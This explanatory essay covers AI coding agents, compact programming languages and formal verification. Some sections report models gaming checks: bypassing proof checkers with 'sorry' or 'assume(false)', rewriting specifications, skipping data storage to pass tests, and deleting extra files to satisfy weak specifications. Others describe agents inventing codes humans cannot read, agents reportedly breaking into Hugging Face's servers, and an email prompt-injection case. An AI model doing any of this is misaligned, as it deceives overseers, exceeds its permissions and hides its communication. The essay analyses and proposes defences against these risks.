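Modular, the company behind the Python-like language Mojo, argued against relying on explanations long before Huntley's essay. In its view, a programming language both instructs a computer and lets people tell each other exactly what a program is meant to do. Models can help explain complicated code, but Modular thinks a project should still keep a single readable version that everyone treats as authoritative. It asks whether anyone would release an app that takes payments without checking the billing code.

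Modular sells tools for a readable language, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its essay also relies partly on models being unreliable, and it dates from the month after Mojo's first numbered release, when models made far more mistakes than they do now. The argument about shared meaning doesn't depend on how reliable models are. Two people who ask for an explanation of the same function may get different answers, each leaving out something different. If they disagree about how the program handles refunds, they need a single text to settle the question.

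Huntley's approach could help people who can't read code. A finance director may understand the billing rules better than any programmer but be unable to check them in Python, and a good explanation would let them take part in the review. That is a reason to produce explanations, but the code should still be readable because somebody has to confirm that the explanation matches it.

### Could models skip source code altogether?

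The most extreme compact language would be the *binary*, the file of instructions that a processor runs. Elon Musk predicted at a 2026 staff meeting of his company xAI that AI would soon write programs this way. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk coding was a top job for decades* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the AI just creates the binary directly" and that source code would probably be unnecessary by the end of the year. Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026) reports that he expects compilers to become unnecessary too.

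As of December 2026, coding agents still normally write source code and leave the binary to a compiler. One good reason is cost. In *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, engrlog (2026) quotes the software founder Glauber Costa, who points out that compiling uses only ordinary processor time, which is cheaper than tokens. According to engrlog, even the Linux kernel, a very large program, costs less than a dollar to compile.

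A tiny C program shows the difference in size:

```
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) { puts("Hello"); return 0; }
```

This source code is 63 bytes, or about 20 tokens. A typical compiler on 64-bit Linux turns it into a file of about 16,000 bytes. If a model needed one token per byte, writing that file would take about 800 times as many tokens as the source and cost 64 cents instead of less than a tenth of a cent.

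That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the file is padding and information for loading the program, and a model could leave much of it out. The instructions themselves can be very compact. For example, `total += price * quantity` takes about six tokens as source code. If the three values are already in the processor, the binary version can be just five bytes, here written as pairs of digits and letters:

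`0f af c1 01 c2`

So binary code isn't always much longer than source code. A more serious problem is that mistakes are easy to miss. In this example, changing `c1` to `c2` makes the processor multiply the price by the running total instead of the quantity. The program still runs but gives a wrong bill. In source code, the same mistake would read `total += price * total`, which a reviewer might well question.

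Binary code is also awkward to change. Many instructions that jump to another part of the program contain the distance to it in bytes. If a model adds an instruction in between, it also has to correct that distance, whereas a compiler recalculates such distances automatically. A different type of processor needs a different binary, while the same source code can often be compiled for both.

Musk also claims that a model could write a more efficient binary than any compiler can. Costa replies that such a model would do better to write an improved compiler. People could test that compiler once and then use it for millions of programs. If the model wrote each binary directly, it would discard decades of testing, and somebody would have to check every binary separately.

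engrlog argues that people couldn't review or audit such programs at all. That goes too far, since security researchers regularly analyse malicious software without its source code. But the work is slow and requires specialists, so few teams could do it for every update.

In a looser sense, part of Musk's forecast has already come true. Sethi asked for a program, got one that worked and never looked at the code. But the source code still existed, so someone else could audit it later.

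### Codes that agents invent for each other

ilo and Tacit have published rules that anyone can look up. Agents that work together can also develop a shorthand that nobody designed or wrote down. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, an open-source platform for studying how this happens.

In one of its scenarios, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. One agent can observe the alien's symptoms but doesn't know how to treat it. Another plays a doctor who knows the treatments but can't see the patient. The alien gets worse if they take too long to communicate, so they have a reason to keep their messages short.

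The agents began in plain English. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the project, gives the example of a full sentence that had shrunk to `@D8fB` several rounds later. The other agent still understood and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to use a code, and they had no reason to hide anything.

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) reports that people couldn't understand these languages, which had reusable parts that the agents could combine to form new messages. The languages developed only when the agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently, ran on strong models, and had a "postmortem" stage in which they could agree on conventions. Once a language existed, weaker models could learn it by seeing it in use.

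These were messages rather than programs, which matters to an auditor. A compiler gives a program a definite meaning, so an auditor can run even a hard-to-read program or trace it step by step. `@D8fB` has no compiler, so somebody would have to work out what it means by studying how the agents use it and respond to it.

The results still matter for software, because coding agents increasingly work in teams and exchange plans and bug reports. If the team's developer wants to save tokens, the agents may face similar pressure to be brief. People could then have readable code but no understandable record of why the agents wrote it that way. Schmidt Sciences warns that this would make it harder to detect collusion or trace the source of an error, and would prevent a person from taking over from an agent partway through a job.

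This may already have happened outside such experiments. According to Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Schmidt Sciences says these agents developed shorthand on a hidden message board.

Leaving out the postmortem might prevent a new code from developing, but it wouldn't stop agents from picking up one that already exists. A developer could instead require agents to communicate in plain English, which would use more tokens but allow people to supervise them.

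### Which risks come from compact languages?

Many of the worries about compact code apply to any code a model writes. Undetected faults are mostly a problem of volume. Anthropic reports that AI now generates most of the code merged into its systems, according to Allwork.Space. If a team's models triple the amount of code and the same people review it in the same hours, each line gets a third of the attention, whether it's in Python or Tacit. A compact language makes this worse if people have to read it directly, because a program with fewer tokens can contain just as many decisions to check. If the code can be reliably converted into Python, the language should make little difference.

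An attacker can plant a flaw in any language, for instance in a library that nobody has checked. But a compact language adds places to hide one, such as the converter or a separate file of names. A new compiler also has few users who might notice a flaw. This risk is partly specific to new languages, and a team can reduce it by converting the code to an established language before running it.

Responsibility is already unclear when a model writes code and a person approves it. A compact language can involve another party, the developer of the tool that converts the code into a readable version for review. If a billing program charges customers twice, the reviewer may say that the readable version was correct, while the tool's developer may blame the names that somebody else supplied. When the reviewed text is also the text that runs, everyone knows what the reviewer approved. A team that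 uses a separate readable version should keep an exact copy of what the reviewer saw.

People lose skill mainly by letting models write the code. Huntley says he hasn't written code by hand for two years, and someone who stops writing code may gradually get worse at judging it. That could happen just as easily in Python. But with a new compact language, hardly anyone has the skill to begin with, so a company can't simply hire an experienced reviewer. Huntley would answer that models make languages much easier to learn, and he encourages people to try Haskell over a weekend. A weekend may be enough to learn to follow one function, but judging whether a large program is safe takes much more experience.

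Dependence on a particular model is the risk that varies most between languages. Many models and millions of people can maintain a Python program. If only one model writes a compact language well, the company selling that model could raise the price or withdraw it, leaving customers with few alternatives. Users of a re-encoding can avoid this by converting everything back to the original language. Tacit's author lists conversion to and from C and Rust only as a possible future improvement. Until that exists, a team leaving Tacit would need to have its programs rewritten, probably by another model, and then check that the new versions behaved the same way.

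## Can proofs take the place of reading the code?

A machine could check that a rewritten program behaves correctly if someone stated precisely what the program must do. In *formal verification*, that statement is the *specification*, and a proof shows that the program meets it for every possible input. If people could rely on the proof, they wouldn't have to read the program, and it wouldn't matter how terse the language was. Models have become good at writing such proofs. The specification is the weak point, because a program can meet it and still do the wrong thing.

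### How the checking works

The proposal has four steps:

1. A person writes the specification, or approves one that a model has drafted.
2. A model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A checker, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before.
4. If the checker rejects the proof, the model reads the error and tries again.

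Here is the adding-up loop from earlier in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. It adds the numbers from 1 to `n`:

```
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n && 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. When `n` is 7, the right side is 56, so the sum has to be 28. The `invariant` line belongs to the proof and gives a fact that must hold before and after every pass through the loop. Dafny checks it like this:

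- Before the first pass, `i` and `s` are both 0, so both sides of the equation are 0.
- Each pass adds *i* + 1 to the sum, which adds 2(*i* + 1) to the left side. Since *i*(*i* + 1) + 2(*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2), the right side grows by the same amount.
- The loop stops when `i` reaches `n`, and at that point the invariant is the same as the specification.

This covers every value of `n`, while a test covers only the values somebody tries. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, says in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that testing finds plenty of problems, but you never know whether it has found them all.

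Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if a model makes things up: the checker rejects a bad proof and the model has to try again. He says the checker is small and verified, so getting a false proof past it is almost impossible. This is truer of Lean, a language that mathematicians also use, than of Dafny or of Verus, which adds specifications and proofs to Rust. In Lean, a small core program checks every step. Dafny and Verus leave most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, which makes the model's work easier, but the solver is a large program that people have to trust.

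### A sorting program that returns nothing

This Dafny program is supposed to sort a list of numbers:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The specification requires only that no number in the result be larger than a later one. The program throws away all the data and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts it, and the proof is valid, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

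Adding a requirement that the result be as long as the input doesn't solve the problem. These are wrong answers that successively stricter specifications would allow for the list 3, 1, 3:

| Specification | Wrong answer it allows |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | an empty list |
| In order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and made up of the same values | 1, 1, 3 |
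| In order, with each value appearing as often as in the input | none |

The last version needs one more line of Dafny, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. This specification still doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tried every possible order until it found the right one would pass, even though 20 different numbers can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways. If the list held customer records sorted by surname, the specification also wouldn't determine which of two customers named Smith comes first.

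In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) treats whether the code meets the specification as an entirely separate question from whether the specification fits its purpose. He thinks a programming language can do little about the second question, because the purpose usually depends on something outside the computer.

### What else people have to trust

A model that can't find a proof may try to bypass the checker. In Lean, the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny and Verus, the verifier accepts whatever comes after `assume(false)`, because anything follows from a false statement. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, screened models' answers for tricks like these, including some that models had tried during the experiments. They also stopped models from editing the specification, since a model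 could otherwise replace it with one that is always true.

A proof about source code also doesn't cover mistakes that the compiler introduces, or a hidden change like Thompson's. One solution is to prove properties of the compiled file instead. The security company Zellic has done this with a 64-bit x86 program running on Linux. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes this is the first published proof to cover such a process from start to finish. Proofs like this would be especially useful for new languages. Someone could use Tacit's unreviewed compiler without trusting it, as long as a proof covered each program it produced.

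Such a proof relies on a mathematical description of the processor and the operating system, which could also be wrong. The same problem arises when a model translates existing code into Lean to reason about it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 do this with the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed real bugs. But Tolmach and Klaus point out that a proof covers only the version in the proof language. If the translation left something out, the code people run could still have a bug there. A reviewer who reads a faulty conversion of the code could miss a bug for much the same reason.

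### Truss and Bend

Two recent languages make proofs a routine part of agents' work. Bret Taylor, a co-creator of Google Maps, released one of them, Truss, in November 2026. His repository, finiteloop's *Truss*, presents it as a language for software that agents write. Truss packages come with proofs of their contracts. Suppose a package's contract is that its calendar function never returns a date that doesn't exist. Anyone who installs the package could check the proof instead of reading the code or trusting the author.

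That would help with flaws hidden in libraries that nobody has reviewed, but only if the flaws violate the contract. If the contract for a calendar function requires only that it return valid dates, the function could satisfy it and still send those dates to a stranger. To rule that out, the contract would also have to cover the function's effects.

Bend keeps a project's rules in a file called `LAWS.bend` and the proofs, which a model writes, in `PROOF.bend`. In the example on its website, the law for a small game is that no sequence of moves from the starting board leads to a win. A user asks Claude to make the board wrap around, so that a piece leaving one side reappears on the other. The change makes winning possible, and without the law it is accepted. When the law is in place, Claude has to keep trying until it has blocked the new route with a wall and proved that the game still can't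 be won.

Bend's website says that its checker takes a second at most, compared with minutes for Lean on a medium-sized project, so an agent can run it after every change. The site also claims that merging a bug is mathematically impossible. This is true only of bugs that break a law, and only if the checker works correctly, but the same page says that users should expect bugs in Bend.

The example law also has a loophole, because it depends on a function called `is_won`. A model that could edit `is_won` could make it always return false, and every version of the game would then obey the law. A reviewer would need to protect or reread every function that a law mentions. A team should also run the checker themselves, because Bend's suggested setup only instructs the agent to run it before saving its work.

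Programs in both languages take more tokens to write, in return for more assurance. Even in the short Dafny loop, the specification and the invariant add roughly 35 tokens to a program of about 50. Larger proofs can be much longer than the code. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

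Some of those tokens may be worth spending. Minsky (2026), in *Formal methods and the future of programming*, expects formal methods to help agents solve harder problems by giving them better feedback. In the database example from Lorica (2026), *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, an agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed the tests. If the agent had needed to prove that reading a record returns whatever was last written there, the checker would have rejected the change immediately.

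### How well models write verified programs

Bursuc and colleagues ran the largest early test in 2025. They gave nine models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof, with no further training. The models normally had five attempts per task and saw the checker's errors in between. These are the shares of tasks they solved:

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
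|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The often quoted figure of 82% for Dafny combines the results of all nine models, so any one model alone had a lower success rate. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus was harder than Dafny partly because it deals with the limits of real computers. For example, a model has to prove that no number becomes too big for the space set aside for it, as happened in Tacit's prime checker. They suspect Lean was harder because the models had mostly learned to prove mathematical theorems in it and had seen few proofs about code.

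Most of the solutions were under 100 lines, and longer ones failed more often. But harder problems also tend to need longer programs, so a terser notation wouldn't necessarily help.

Bursuc and colleagues also checked whether the specifications matched what their writers had intended. They examined five randomly chosen successful answers for each combination of language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sampled successes, the model had proved something other than what was intended. The sample was small, but the success rates count all of these answers as successes.

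Scores were already rising quickly. On an easier test of 782 Dafny programs, where the code exists and the model only adds the hints the verifier needs, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. For 96% of the programs, at least one model succeeded. Newer tests resemble real projects more closely. In Dalek Bench, models complete and repair proofs inside an existing Lean project. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses it alongside the vericoding tasks.

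By October 2026, models were verifying real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs.

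The proofs covered 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests feed random data into the program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. That is a much stronger guarantee than passing tests on many random inputs. But the proofs don't show that the output is correct, so a library that turned every photo into a black square could still pass. They also assume a RISC-V processor, while most laptops and servers have x86 or ARM processors, which run different compiled files.

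At 10 tokens per line, the proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) come to 1.8 billion tokens. Writing them out once would cost $72,000 at the Claude Fable 5.2 price given earlier, or a little under $600 per library. Unless a program generated many of the lines, the real cost was probably much higher, because this estimate leaves out reasoning and failed attempts.

### Why proofs could become ordinary

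Kleppmann's forecast that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream depends mostly on cost. His example is seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years (Minsky says 25) and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day of a specialist's time per line of code. For most software, Kleppmann says, a proof would cost more than the bugs do, and users usually bear the cost of the bugs anyway.

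At the $60 an hour used earlier for a reviewer, half a day costs $240. A model could write 23 lines of proof for about a cent. Even if it used a hundred times as many tokens on reasoning and failed attempts, the proof would cost under a dollar per line of code. A company that couldn't justify verifying its billing program at $240 a line might well do it at a dollar a line, as long as the model succeeds.

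Kleppmann also argues that models make proofs more necessary, because people can't review all the code that models write. He would rather trust model-written code that comes with a proof than handwritten code. He expects that people will eventually ignore the program itself, as they now ignore the machine code compilers produce.

People can ignore machine code because the source code fully determines what it should do, but a specification often leaves part of a program's intended behavior open, as the sorting example shows. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, and that reading one takes expertise. He still counts this as progress, because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand.

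Businesses have started to act on similar reasoning. Minsky spent 25 years telling people that his employer, the trading firm Jane Street, had no interest in formal methods, and is now building a team for them. Barrett co-founded &Truth, which has raised $70 million to automate formal software verification (Kim, 2026). These decisions show that well-informed people expect the costs to fall, but they don't show that proofs work for everyday business software.

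### Proving that a plan is safe

Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* applies the same approach to agents' actions, such as sending messages and deleting files. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize her email, and one message contains instructions to forward the summary to an outsider. An agent that reads the message and then decides what to do may follow those instructions.

Meijer would have the agent write its entire plan before it reads any email, so that nothing in a message can add a step. A checker would then compare the plan with a policy, for example that nothing from the mailbox may go to an address outside the company, and the agent could carry out the plan only if it passed. Java has long checked programs in a similar way before running them. Meijer prefers checking the plan to monitoring the agent, because some of the data may already have gotten out by the time a monitor detects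 a leak. He acknowledged that nobody had formally measured how planning in advance affects the quality of an agent's answers.

Meijer also gives an example of a specification that is too weak. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The obvious specification is that neither file exists afterwards. The agent deletes every file ending in `.txt`, which takes one step instead of two and meets the specification.

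The remedy is a *frame condition*, which states what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the deletion tool: files that don't match the pattern it receives must remain. He writes that the agent's shortcut then fails the check. As printed, though, it would still pass. The agent gave the tool the pattern `*.txt`, and the tool correctly left all other kinds of file alone. The agent's own task needs the condition too:

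for every file except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`: it exists afterwards if and only if it existed before

Even this specification requires only that the other files still exist, so an agent could empty them all and still pass. An expert left this gap in a two-file example meant to demonstrate the problem, so people will also leave gaps in specifications for real software.

Meijer expects developers to combine proofs with runtime checks for conditions that are difficult or impossible to prove beforehand.

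### What resists specification

Many programmers doubt that proofs apply to their work. No formula can capture whether a checkout page confuses customers. Clients often discover what they want only after using a first version, so there is nothing to specify at the start. A shop's software also depends on a database, a browser and a payment company, any of which can change without warning.

A specification doesn't have to cover the whole program. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from GitHub Next and Microsoft Research in which a planning agent asks the team what the software should do. It records the answers in plain language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens," and two people have to approve them. The kit turns what it can into a Verus specification, which the coding agent must prove its code meets. It uses tests for the rest, including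 user interfaces and other companies' libraries. For an online shop, a proof might show that no refund exceeds the original payment, while people would review and test the checkout page.

Some useful properties also don't depend on what a program is for. Almost nobody wants a program to crash, so Anthropic and Theorem could prove the same kind of property for 123 unrelated libraries. A translated program likewise always has to match the original. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, people defined once how to generate the specifications for translating code from Rocq, another proof language, into Lean, and models then completed many verified translations. Theorem, which sells verification, reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. The approach makes sense for moving programs out of a compact language that a team no longer wants to use.

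These replies are weaker when requirements change. A model can redo a proof easily, but somebody has to decide whether a failed proof means the code is wrong or the rule is out of date. If the designers of Bend's game had decided to make it winnable, the law would have blocked the change.

It is also difficult to prove that a program will behave correctly when it interacts with other systems. A proof that a shop charges each customer once might assume that the payment company processes every request exactly once. If a network fault made the company process a request twice, the customer would pay double, and the proof would still be valid. Checking actual payments would catch the double charge, but it would not prove that every customer is charged once.

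### Is a specification easier to audit than the code?

It depends on the program. Compression is a good case. Lorica describes lean-zip, a project that proves an essential property of compression software in Lean:

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*, for every *x*

A person can understand that line in a few seconds, while the program that satisfies it is far longer and more complicated. But the line alone is a weak specification, because a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it without making anything smaller.

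Proofs are a poor substitute for reading code that implements business rules. Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of 100 items or more. The specification would give the price, the threshold and the discount, and so would the code. Bursuc and colleagues found that specifications in existing test collections sometimes simply repeat the algorithm. An auditor then has to read the same logic in a less familiar notation. If someone typed 10 instead of 100 in the specification, a model would write code that discounts orders of 10 items and prove that it meets the specification.

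A short specification can also be hard to audit because the mistake is often a missing requirement. If a program wrongly returns an empty list, a reader can see the fault in the code. The specification that allows this has only one line, which is correct, so the reader has to think of the requirement it leaves out.

This problem is worse if a model writes the specification and nobody checks it. Lavaee and colleagues call it "vibe verification" when a model proves its own code against weak conditions that it also chose. They think a green checkmark on the wrong specification is worse than none. Bend's website suggests asking the agent to write laws for anything that should never break, so Bend's users could easily end up relying on weak laws that the agent chose.

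A reviewer could test a specification by asking a second model for the most useless program that still passes the checker. For the first sorting specification, the model would quickly find a program that always returns an empty list. The reviewer wouldn't have to trust the second model, because the checker would confirm that the useless program passes. But if the model found no such program, the specification might still have a gap.

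If proofs let people stop reading code, terse languages would lose their greatest disadvantage, but they would save very little. With 23 lines of proof for each line of code, as in seL4, halving the length of the code would shorten the code and proof together by about 2%. A shorter notation for proofs could save much more, and nobody would need to read the proofs either. People would still have to read the specification, so it would need clear names and familiar notation.
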